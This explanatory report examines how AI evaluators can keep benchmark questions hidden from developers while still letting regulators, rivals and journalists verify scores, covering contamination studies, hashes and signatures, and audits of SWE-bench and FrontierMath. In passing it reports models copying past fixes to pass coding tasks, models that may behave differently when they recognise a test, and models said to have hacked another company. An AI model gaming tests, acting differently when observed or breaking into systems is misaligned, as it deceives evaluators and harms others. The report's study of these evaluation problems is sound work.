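# Keeping AI Tests Secret While Letting Others Verify the Results

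## What is kept secret, and what others need to check

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Someone gives the model a set of tasks, scores the answers and reports the result. Researchers call the set a benchmark when they use the same tasks to compare many models. Developers cite benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments have begun to rely on tests by outsiders. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists external evaluation among its measures.

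A developer that has an AI test's questions can train its model on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score then overstates the model's ability. Researchers call this contamination. Hiding the questions guards against it, but people who can't see them must then take the result on trust.

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator, such as a small non-profit, has written 1,000 prompts and an answer key to test how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws in software. It has published none of the prompts. A developer has a new model and keeps the model's weights (the billions of learned numbers that make it up) on its own servers. The evaluator runs the test and announces that the model solved 730 of the 1,000 problems. Three outsiders who have seen neither the prompts nor the weights have to decide whether to believe this result: a regulator who may demand extra safeguards before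 the model goes on sale, a rival laboratory whose own model solved 700, and a journalist on deadline.

### What can be hidden, and from whom

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) separates a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the prompts, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the marks into one score. The design includes what the makers want to measure, their evidence that the scores measure it, and how they wrote and sampled the questions.

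The test procedure needs its own heading, covering the model version, the settings and tools, the number of attempts at each question and how the evaluator graded the answers. These choices can change a score substantially. OpenAI reported that two settings tripled its scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. It had met the problem before, when low scores on a public benchmark turned out to come from a generic harness (the software that feeds tasks to a model and collects its answers) that discarded the model's reasoning messages. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but a careless or hostile tester could also lower a score by the same means.

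The results and the model itself can also be kept secret. An evaluator can publish results question by question, as a single number, or not at all. Bucknall and colleagues list what a developer may want to keep private about a model: its weights, architecture, training methods and training data, the sampling procedures that produce its answers, the details of its safeguards, and even the exact version under test. An evaluator needs some of this information. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation, where P<sub>M</sub> is the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> is the information that the evaluator requires. If the two sets overlap, the evaluation has a privacy problem. If the evaluator's private information, P<sub>E</sub>, also overlaps with what the owner requires, R<sub>M</sub>, the problem is mutual. In the invented case, the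 evaluator would like to know exactly which version it tested, and the developer would like to see the 270 problems that its model failed, at least so that it can dispute the marking.

It also matters whether a test is hidden from the model, the public or the developer. A model has to read a question to answer it, so a prompt can be hidden from the model only until the test begins, by keeping it out of the training data and off any web page the model can search. The model never needs to see the answer key. Hiding a prompt from the public does not hide it from the developer, who may be the only outsider with a copy. Here, a "hidden test" means one whose content the evaluator withholds from the model's developer. Besides preventing contamination, an evaluator may want to keep dangerous information from spreading. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a test of dangerous skills may itself contain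 such information. A collection of 1,000 exploitable flaws would be an example.

### Why an ordinary test hands over the questions

Most outside evaluators reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this black-box access and says it is typical of current third-party evaluations. Evaluators with black-box access can send queries and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's internal workings.

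In the invented case, the evaluator's script sends the first prompt over the internet to the developer's servers. Encryption protects the prompt from eavesdroppers on the way, but the servers decrypt it on arrival because the model needs the text to produce an answer. The servers send the answer back, and the evaluator compares it with the answer key on its own machine. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the prompts as reaching the model's owner in plain text. After 1,000 rounds, the developer's computers have handled every prompt in full and could have logged them all. Truong and colleagues contrast this with school examinations, where candidates can remember only a little of the test. The answer key stays on the evaluator's machine, but this gives limited protection because a developer that has the questions can have its engineers write the answers.

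The main safeguard against training on logged prompts is the developer's promise not to. OpenAI has said since March 2023 that it does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default its abuse-monitoring logs may hold prompts and responses for up to 30 days. Eligible customers can get "zero data retention", which means that OpenAI keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its stated reason is that some attacks only become visible across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored data, a tamper-proof log records each exception, and deletion is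 automatic unless the safety systems flag the material or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. However, Anthropic tells some organisations that they are eligible to use one of these models, Claude Fable, with zero retention.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider it tests. It still calls the questions it uses for leading commercial models "Semi-Private", because some may leak over time once they have gone to outside servers. When Anthropic's retention rule came in, the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. ARC Prize treated the possibility that a developer might train on logged prompts as real enough to forgo a result, though none of this is evidence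 that any developer has done so.

Evaluators can also keep their questions secret by running the model privately. This is easy with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, because the evaluator can download it. It rarely happens with proprietary models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that either the company risks its intellectual property or the evaluator risks disclosing "the test" to the "tested".

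### Five questions about a score

The regulator, the rival and the journalist are no better able to verify the score even if the evaluator manages to keep its prompts from the developer. "Can you verify the score?" is also too vague, because it combines five questions that need different evidence.

1. **Did the evaluator fix the test in advance?** An evaluator that favoured the developer could run 1,200 prompts, look at the answers, drop 200 that the model failed and announce that the test had always had 1,000. One that disliked the developer could drop successes.

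2. **Did the test run on the stated model?** Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could swap versions between the test and the commercial release, so that the score describes a model nobody can buy. Substitution can also happen without any intent to deceive. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the system flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through, and that the record of the switch sat in a separate log event and not in the response. A tester who read only the responses would have credited one model with another's work.

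3. **Did the evaluator score the answers correctly?** The key may contain errors, the matching rule may reject a right answer in an unexpected format, or someone may simply have added up wrongly. An outsider who sees only "73 per cent" cannot tell.

4. **Did the parties report every run?** Publishing only the favourable results is selective reporting. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model and published only the strongest, as Truong and colleagues recount. A little arithmetic shows what that could do in the invented case. Take 27 variants of a model, each with an independent 70 per cent chance on every question. Luck alone spreads their scores with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and the best of the 27 will on average come out near 73 per cent.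 That is the developer's entire lead over its rival.

5. **Does the test measure what its makers say it measures?** Psychologists call this validity. If most of the 1,000 prompts ask for the names of well-known flaws, a high score shows a good memory for security trivia and says little about breaking into anything. The answer can depend on the developer's secrets as well as the evaluator's. Bucknall and colleagues recall GPT-4's much-admired drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams, which looks less remarkable once one considers that the training data may have held many TikZ animals.

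Honest answers to the first four questions would not settle the fifth, because a worthless test can still be finalized in advance, run on the right model, marked correctly and reported in full.

The three outsiders also differ in how they can check the results. The regulator may be able to compel access to the prompts, so it can use restricted verification, which only those who hold the secret can carry out. The rival cannot have the prompts because it is also a developer and would see the test before its next model is given it. The journalist needs either open verification, which anyone can carry out with public information, or an appointed checker, an outside body that sees the secret material in confidence and vouches for it to everyone else.

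### Hashes, keys and signatures

Cryptography offers a few tools for proving things about a document without relying on anyone's reputation. The simplest is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US government's standards institute, NIST, specifies several ways to calculate one. One of these, SHA-256, turns a file of any practical length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. It is computationally infeasible to work back from a hash to a file that produces it, or to find two different files with the same hash. Changing even a comma in one prompt will almost certainly change the hash. The evaluator can therefore commit to one particular file by publishing its hash before the test. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and compare, which confirms that the file is unchanged but doesn't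 show whether its prompts are good.

A digital signature ties a document to its author. The author has two related numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which goes to everyone. To sign a report, the author's software hashes it and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the report, the signature and the public key can then check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the report has changed. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) states that anybody can verify a signature, but only the holder of the private key can generate one. The author cannot easily disown the report later, because the recipient can show the signature to a third party.

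With a signed report, the journalist could confirm in seconds that the figure of 73 per cent came from the evaluator and that nobody had altered it since. The check would also succeed if the evaluator had made the figure up. It assumes that the journalist has the evaluator's real public key and that the private key has not leaked. Signatures are an attractive model because only one party can sign but anyone can check. A hidden test does not allow this kind of separation, because anyone who rechecks the marking needs the same questions and answers that would let them cheat.

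### Which part of a test is its key?

Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a good cipher in an 1883 article on military cryptography. The second was that it should cause no trouble if the enemy stole the system. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern form: a system's security must depend only on the choice of its keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". It requires designers to assume that the opponent has the method, but not to publish it. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that keys be easy to change. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that every secret is a place where a system can break, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

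Under this principle, the evaluator in the invented case would treat the 1,000 prompts and their answers as the key and assume that the developer knows the rest: the subject, how the questions were written, the settings and the grading method. Truong and colleagues would also hide the aggregation formula. Chatbot Arena's ranking formula was public and fixed, which they argue gave developers a reason to optimise for the site's own dynamics. But the formula is an awkward secret by Kerckhoffs's standard, because an evaluator who replaces it can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

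Evaluators can also try to keep less of the test secret. Truong and colleagues describe benchmarks that generate new questions from templates at the moment of testing. The evaluator could then publish the generator and hide only the random numbers that select the questions, which are about as short and easy to replace as a cryptographic key. But the developer could generate a million practice questions from the same templates. This raises the fifth question again, because a model trained on them might have learned only the templates and not the skill.

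The analogy between test questions and private keys fails because using a question reveals it. In a sound scheme, a private key can sign a million documents without being revealed, but the developer receives a test question the first time anyone sends it through the API. Each use makes the question less valuable, and how much less depends on what the developer keeps and does with it. ARC Prize accounts for this by releasing a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, as the older questions become more exposed.

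### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Advocates of secret tests would hide the questions, answers and scoring rules from developers, and consider a score that reflects real ability more important than letting outsiders reproduce the result. Advocates of open tests would publish everything so that anyone can rerun and criticise the test, and would handle contamination by continually adding new questions. Truong and colleagues argue for split disclosure, in which the evaluator publishes the test's design and hides its content. Trask and colleagues propose bringing the prompts and the model's weights together inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read, so that neither side sees the other's secret.

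## The case for hiding tests from developers

Advocates of secret tests argue that a developer cannot train on questions it has never had. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, proposed that benchmark makers never release their benchmarks, run them under controlled conditions and keep refreshing them, so that contamination becomes "impossible by design". They also held that laboratories deliberately tune models towards known benchmarks and publish the favourable results, so a record score may reflect familiarity with the test. Truong and colleagues recount an early warning from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

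### How much a leak raises the score

Developers rarely disclose enough about their training data for outsiders to measure the effect of a leaked test. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) therefore trained dozens of their own small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters (learned numbers), and leaked a test on purpose. They mixed between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems, into ordinary web text.

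Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test set scored about as badly as those trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies made up roughly 2 per cent of its training data. An accidental leak would probably be much smaller.

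The gains came from memorization. When the researchers changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, the scores fell back to near zero, the level of the uncontaminated models.

A more sensitive measure picked up much smaller leaks. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts the text of the correct solutions, and Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it with the formula

L(C, R) = E(R) + C<sub>0</sub>(R) · C<sup>−α(R)</sup>

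where C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of leaked copies, and E is a floor that no amount of extra computing can lower. C<sub>0</sub> and α set how fast the loss approaches that floor. The estimated floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. A single copy took almost every model below the floor for clean data, so by this measure one leaked copy was worth more than unlimited computing. That comparison extrapolates a long way from a handful of small models, and one copy hardly moved the scores themselves.

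The researchers also found that fresh training text weakens the effect of a leak. The extra text began to reduce the advantage at 32 leaked copies in the 34-million-parameter models and at just one in the 93-million-parameter models. Commercial developers train far larger models, which should gain more from a leak, but they also use much more fresh text, which should reduce that gain. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger at that scale.

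Evidence about released models is older and less direct. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 models using MATH and GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. They had ChatGPT reword the problems and then checked whether each model predicted the original text better than the new version, which would suggest that it had trained on the original. About half of the models showed such signs, but this figure is for questions that the benchmarks' makers publish for training. Developers are allowed to use those questions, although comparisons become unfair when some do so without disclosing it.

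Xu and colleagues found less evidence that models had trained on the test questions themselves. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, correctly completed every five-token passage they sampled from 25 of the MATH test problems. Their method could also miss leaks, because a model that had trained equally on the practice and test questions might look like one that had seen neither. They recommended that benchmark makers encrypt their test questions or keep them private.

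### Why unpredictable tests discourage gaming

Economists argued for secrecy long before language models existed. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the argument to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they could not know which parts would be tested. They also describe how American law schools responded when the magazine U.S. News published the weights behind its law school ranking. Schools cut full-time places to raise their median entry scores and created jobs for their own graduates.

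*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) shows mathematically how an unpredictable decision can remove the reason to cheat. In an AI version of the paper's simplest example, half of all models are capable and half are weak. A certificate is worth 1 to any developer, and the developer of a weak model can, at a cost of 0.5, train it to look capable without making it any better.

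Suppose the evaluator certifies every model that looks capable. A developer with a weak model gains 1 by drilling it and loses only 0.5, so every such developer drills. All the models then look alike, and the evaluator will be right about only half of them whatever it does.

Suppose instead that the evaluator promises to certify all models that look capable and a random half of those that look weak. Drilling now raises a weak model's chance of certification from 50 to 100 per cent. That gain is worth 0.5, the same as the cost of drilling, so no developer drills. The evaluator is right about all of the capable models and half of the weak ones, or 75 per cent overall.

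Braverman and Garg prove a general version of this result. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified candidates waste on looking better. Under mild assumptions about how much effort manipulation takes, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

The evaluator has to be bound by its promise, though. Once nobody drills, it could reject every weak-looking model and be right every time, and developers who expected this would start drilling again. The lottery is also public, so developers know the odds but not the outcome. Braverman and Garg dismiss secrecy as impractical because information leaks over time and people increasingly want such systems to be transparent. Their result supports making decisions unpredictable more than it supports hiding questions.

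Truong and colleagues connect the two by noting that a hidden test with changing questions gives the same model a different score each time. But this randomness is small in a long test, typically a point or two over 1,000 questions. A lottery that certifies half of the weak models is far less predictable. A long hidden test must therefore deter developers mostly because they don't know what to train their models on.

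### A developer with two skills to train

Ederer and colleagues model a worker who divides effort between two tasks without knowing which one the employer will reward more. The model also applies to a developer preparing for a test of two skills, such as finding and repairing security flaws.

In this example, repair costs the developer 25 per cent more effort per unit of progress than finding does, and only the developer knows this. It is considering two plans:

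- **Specialise:** 10 units of progress in finding flaws and none in repair.
- **Spread:** 5 units in finding flaws and 4 in repair.

In the model, the developer's cost is half the square of its total effort, with each unit of repair counted as 1.25 units. Both plans total 10 units of effort, so each costs 50. The developer's reward, in publicity and sales, depends on how the evaluator weights the skills. If the evaluator publishes equal weights, each unit of progress in either skill earns 11.25. If it tosses a coin after the developer has finished to choose the only skill that counts, each unit of progress in that skill earns 22.5 and progress in the other earns nothing.

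| The developer's profit | Specialise | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Published equal weights | 62.5 | 51.25 |
| Coin toss: finding counts | 175 | 62.5 |
| Coin toss: repair counts | −50 | 40 |
| Average over the coin toss | 62.5 | 51.25 |

With published weights, the developer specialises and ignores repair. The coin toss doesn't change the average profits, but a developer who specialises now has an even chance of losing 50. A cautious enough developer will accept an average profit 11.25 lower to be sure of making one.

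The equations of Ederer and colleagues give the best plan exactly. When the evaluator counts only one skill, they reduce to

e<sub>1</sub> + λe<sub>2</sub> = β / (1 + λ)

e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub> = ln λ / (rβ)

Here e<sub>1</sub> is progress in the cheaper skill, e<sub>2</sub> is progress in the more expensive one, λ is the cost ratio (1.25), β is the reward per unit (22.5) and r measures the developer's dislike of risk. When r is 0.01, the best plan is almost exactly 5 units of progress in the cheaper skill and 4 in the other. When r is 0.001, the best plan is about 9.95 units and 0.04, so a developer with very little dislike of risk specialises in the cheaper skill despite the coin toss.

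Publishing a higher weight for repair would be a simpler remedy if the evaluator knew that repair was the harder skill for every developer, but some may find repair easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that even a menu of published rules cannot make both kinds of developer work on both skills, as long as each rule rewards each skill at a constant rate per unit. A rule that gives extra weight to repair is most attractive to the developer that is already good at repair, and that developer would then neglect finding.

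### When published rules work better

In the same model, secrecy is sometimes a mistake. Ederer and colleagues prove that a suitable published rule is better than the coin toss if the evaluator knows which skill takes the developer more effort to improve, or if the developer is not cautious enough to spread its effort. Publication is also better if the evaluator cares little about balance, because the coin toss then adds risk needlessly.

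Their comparison leaves out more complicated published rules, which they acknowledge could do better in theory but consider hard to design and explain. But some of these rules are easy to explain. An evaluator could announce that the final mark will be the lower of the two skill scores, which would give developers a reason to work on both skills even with nothing kept secret.

It is also unclear whether AI developers are as cautious as the argument requires, and neither economic paper studies them. A developer that can train several specialised models and publish only the best result has little to fear from the coin toss, because it collects the 175 when it wins and doesn't report the loss. Selective reporting could therefore undo much of the benefit of hidden weights.

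A more basic issue is that Braverman and Garg assume preparing for the test does not make the AI model better. That is fair for a model that memorises 1,000 answers. But if a developer responds to a published test by training its model on many thousands of varied repair tasks, the model may get better at repairing software, and discouraging this preparation would be a loss. In Ederer and colleagues' economic model, effort is also productive, and secrecy helps only by correcting how that effort is divided among tasks.

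Truong and colleagues, who favour hidden questions, accept that transparency can work better when developers are improving their models rather than gaming the test. They also cite work by Ghalme and colleagues (2021) in which secrecy made decisions less accurate because the people who set the rule did not know what everyone else believed it to be. The economic case for hiding a test is strongest when a developer can easily raise a model's score without adding any skill, and weak when the test is so broad that the only practical way to prepare is to learn the subject.

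### Questions that are dangerous to publish

Publishing some test content, like the 1,000 exploitable flaws in the invented case, would be harmful even if it did not affect the scores. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon would also be dangerous to publish with its answers, which the evaluator needs for marking. HELM, a Stanford benchmark suite that publishes nearly everything else, also withholds some medical questions to protect patients, according to Truong and colleagues.

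Tests that contain dangerous information can justify secrecy for much longer than tests hidden only to prevent contamination. An evaluator can publish its mathematics questions once it stops using them, but it should not release a software attack until the software's owners have fixed the flaw, and it may never be able to release details about weapons.

However, this reason for hiding the test from the public does not necessarily justify hiding it from the developer. To build better safeguards, a developer may need to see the dangerous prompts that its model answered. An evaluator that also wants to keep the prompts from the developer still has to rely on the argument about contamination.

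Publishing a test of behaviour carries a further risk, because a model that recognises the test may act differently than it would in ordinary use.

### What hiding the questions cannot prevent

Keeping test questions secret can stop a developer from training on those exact questions, provided they stay secret through repeated use, but similar questions can still get into the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call this soft contamination in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that share a test question's underlying task or solution but not its wording.

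A search of the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish that data, covered all of the later-stage material and a 1 per cent sample of the rest. It found at least one duplicate of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of about 76 per cent of the Codeforces problems. Developers' usual filters look mainly for matching text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the duplicates. Duplicates can appear without anyone leaking the test. One MBPP exercise, for example, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a common task for programmers.

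The researchers then tested whether such imitations help a model answer questions it has not seen. They split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on imitations of one half, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the seen and unseen halves. On MBPP, accuracy on the unseen half rose by about 7 points. Training on text that resembled the MuSR questions but did not share their solutions made almost no difference.

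They also tried a more realistic proportion of four imitations in every 10,000 training examples, and scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. They wrote these imitations themselves, and had found nothing resembling MuSR in the parts of Olmo 3's data that they searched. The result therefore shows how much that proportion of imitations could raise scores, but not whether imitations had raised Olmo 3's score.

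These findings seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models gained nothing on altered problems, but the two teams trained their models differently. Schaeffer's team trained tiny models from scratch on word-for-word copies. Spiesberger and colleagues started with a capable model of about 7 billion parameters and gave it worked reasoning written by the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. That reasoning may account for some of the improvement, because a better teacher model produced larger gains.

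It is also unclear whether the model had learned anything useful beyond the benchmark. Its score on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, which suggests it had not. But Olmo 3 scored only 28 per cent on those puzzles, against about 24 per cent for guessing, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

An evaluator that publishes half of its questions as examples and hides the other half may get much less protection than it expects, because the developer can train on imitations of the published half and raise its score on the hidden half. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to hide the style of the questions as well, or change it often.

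Secrecy also doesn't fix a badly built test, and it shuts out people who might have noticed the faults. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program scored the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70 per cent. They could find the error because the program, the questions and the solutions were all public.

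## The case for tests that anyone can inspect

Schaeffer and colleagues found that scoring error without needing anyone's permission. Advocates of open tests want outsiders to be able to find every benchmark's faults, repeat its results and dispute what it measures, even if the evaluator objects.

Suppose the evaluator in the invented case had published its 1,000 prompts and its answer key. The rival laboratory could run the developer's released model on them and check whether it solves 730. It could also read the 270 failures and look for good answers the key had rejected. The journalist could ask a security specialist whether the prompts have much to do with breaking into software. If the developer had picked the luckiest of 27 variants, and the luck came from the random sampling of answers, a fresh run would probably score nearer 70 per cent than 73.

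Outsiders who repeat a test also decide how it is run, instead of leaving that to the developer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the centre runs every model on that public programming test itself, with the same setup, so differences in score can't come from each company's choice of settings.

Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, dispute what Humanity's Last Exam measures. The organisers of this well-known set of very hard academic questions kept only those that five chosen models all failed. If two equally able models, A and B, each solve a random half of all possible questions, and the organisers keep only those that A fails, A scores zero and B scores about 50 per cent. Any new model will look better than the five used as a filter, whether or not it is more capable. Outsiders can only make this objection if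 they know how the organisers chose the questions.

The same authors complain that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone decides which models to test, which tasks to change and how to score them.

### Two public programming tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, each taken from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests from the original programmers, which the model doesn't see. Some tests must go from failing to passing, and others must keep passing to show nothing else broke. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and keeping the ones that seemed fair.

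In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every problem that a reviewer flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent).

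In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem is to add support for Python's type hints to pylint, a tool that checks code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the problem description. For example, programmers on the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs at once, and the benchmark's problem describes only one of them, but its tests check all three. A further 5.1 per cent had assorted faults.

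The 59.4 per cent figure covers only problems that OpenAI picked because its own model had trouble with them. Tests that reject good answers are likely to turn up among such problems. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 per cent of the full 500, but the review did not cover 362 of the 500. Choosing problems the model failed also made it hard to find tests so lax that wrong answers pass, because a model appears to solve problems with such tests.

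OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. Leading models went from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent on those tasks in eight months. In July 2026 came OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of this benchmark too. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways:

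- AI agents that could run the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 per cent.

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation, roughly five months after making it.

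A model that failed every broken task could score at most 73 per cent on the agents' count, or 66 per cent on the engineers'. The best score was 80.3 per cent, so the leading model must have passed some tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Lax tests explain only part of the difference, since the engineers chose laxness as the most common fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1 per cent. The model may have passed the other broken tasks by guessing luckily or remembering the original fix. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

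Both audits came from OpenAI, whose models take these tests. Tests that reject good answers lower its scores, which gives it a reason to look for them, and any developer might like to retire a benchmark on which a competitor is ahead. But anyone can open the pylint problem and confirm that the tests import `get_annotation`. Outsiders can also do their own audits. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one contributor described auditing the whole set and finding 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. The contributor told the maintainers, who would have to fix the tasks, and got no reply.

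### A private mathematics test

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Its maker, the research organisation Epoch AI, has published only twelve of them. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. It released the corrected version on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 per cent of problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed out of an original 350. Epoch changed 19 of the 50 problems in the hardest tier, a slightly smaller share than in the rest.

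Outsiders could not have counted the errors themselves. They learned about them because Epoch looked for errors and announced what it found. A less candid evaluator could have fixed the answer key quietly or left it alone, and people who relied on the scores could not have known.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could inspect the questions | Anyone | Anyone, for the 731 public tasks | Epoch; OpenAI for a subset; anyone for 12 |
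| Who did the audit | OpenAI | OpenAI | Epoch |
| Extent of the review | 138 problems that o3 found hard | All 731 by filter, 286 in depth | The full set, with AI assistance |
| Share of the whole set with known faults | At least 16% | 27–34% | 42% |

The bottom row does not prove that hidden tests contain more errors. Epoch reviewed its whole benchmark, while OpenAI closely examined only part of each programming set. The auditors also used different standards, and an answer to a research-level mathematics problem may be harder to get right than a test for a bug fix. Even if the methods matched, three benchmarks would be too few for a comparison.

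Publication did not lead to a quick audit either. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and published its count of the faults 18 months later. FrontierMath appeared in November 2024 and Epoch corrected it after 19 months. Public benchmarks did let outsiders check the audits themselves. A sceptic can examine the tasks behind OpenAI's claim, but has to accept Epoch's word that the 135 corrected problems are now correct. This advantage may grow. OpenAI found that AI models now make it practical to look for such faults at a scale that used to cost too much, and outsiders can use the same models only on questions they can see.

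### Who had seen FrontierMath

FrontierMath had already caused a dispute about who could see its problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the benchmark, while earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent. Epoch disclosed only around that time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known.

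Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, replied publicly that Epoch had made a mistake by not being more open. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch would also keep a holdout set, a group of problems withheld from OpenAI, to check the company's results independently. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and would receive the questions but not the solutions for 50 of them. Epoch AI now states beside its results that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

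None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But OpenAI had seen more of the benchmark than any of its competitors, while readers of the December announcement would have assumed that a private benchmark was hidden from the company reporting the score. The holdout set helps less than it might because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to supply the missing solutions, though this would be slow and very expensive.

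A fully public benchmark would have put every developer in the same position. Publishing who had paid and who had access would have taken less effort and let readers discount the score. Epoch could have published this on the first day without revealing any problems, but it had signed a contract that prevented the disclosure.

### The White House's unpublished framework

A larger dispute began in the summer of 2026 over how the United States government tests the most advanced models. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to produce two things.

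One was a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence.

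The order classifies the measurements but not the framework. However, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that the administration would show the framework only to participating companies, and that the order did not require it to publish the framework. Officials presented the document to companies that day but did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), so even attendees were relying largely on memory.

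The public knows about the document's contents only from unnamed people who attended. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they described a covered model as a closed-source one with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but said the document did not clearly define either term. They also said it had no procedure for telling the public about incidents that models cause before release. This gap was conspicuous because OpenAI had just confirmed that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

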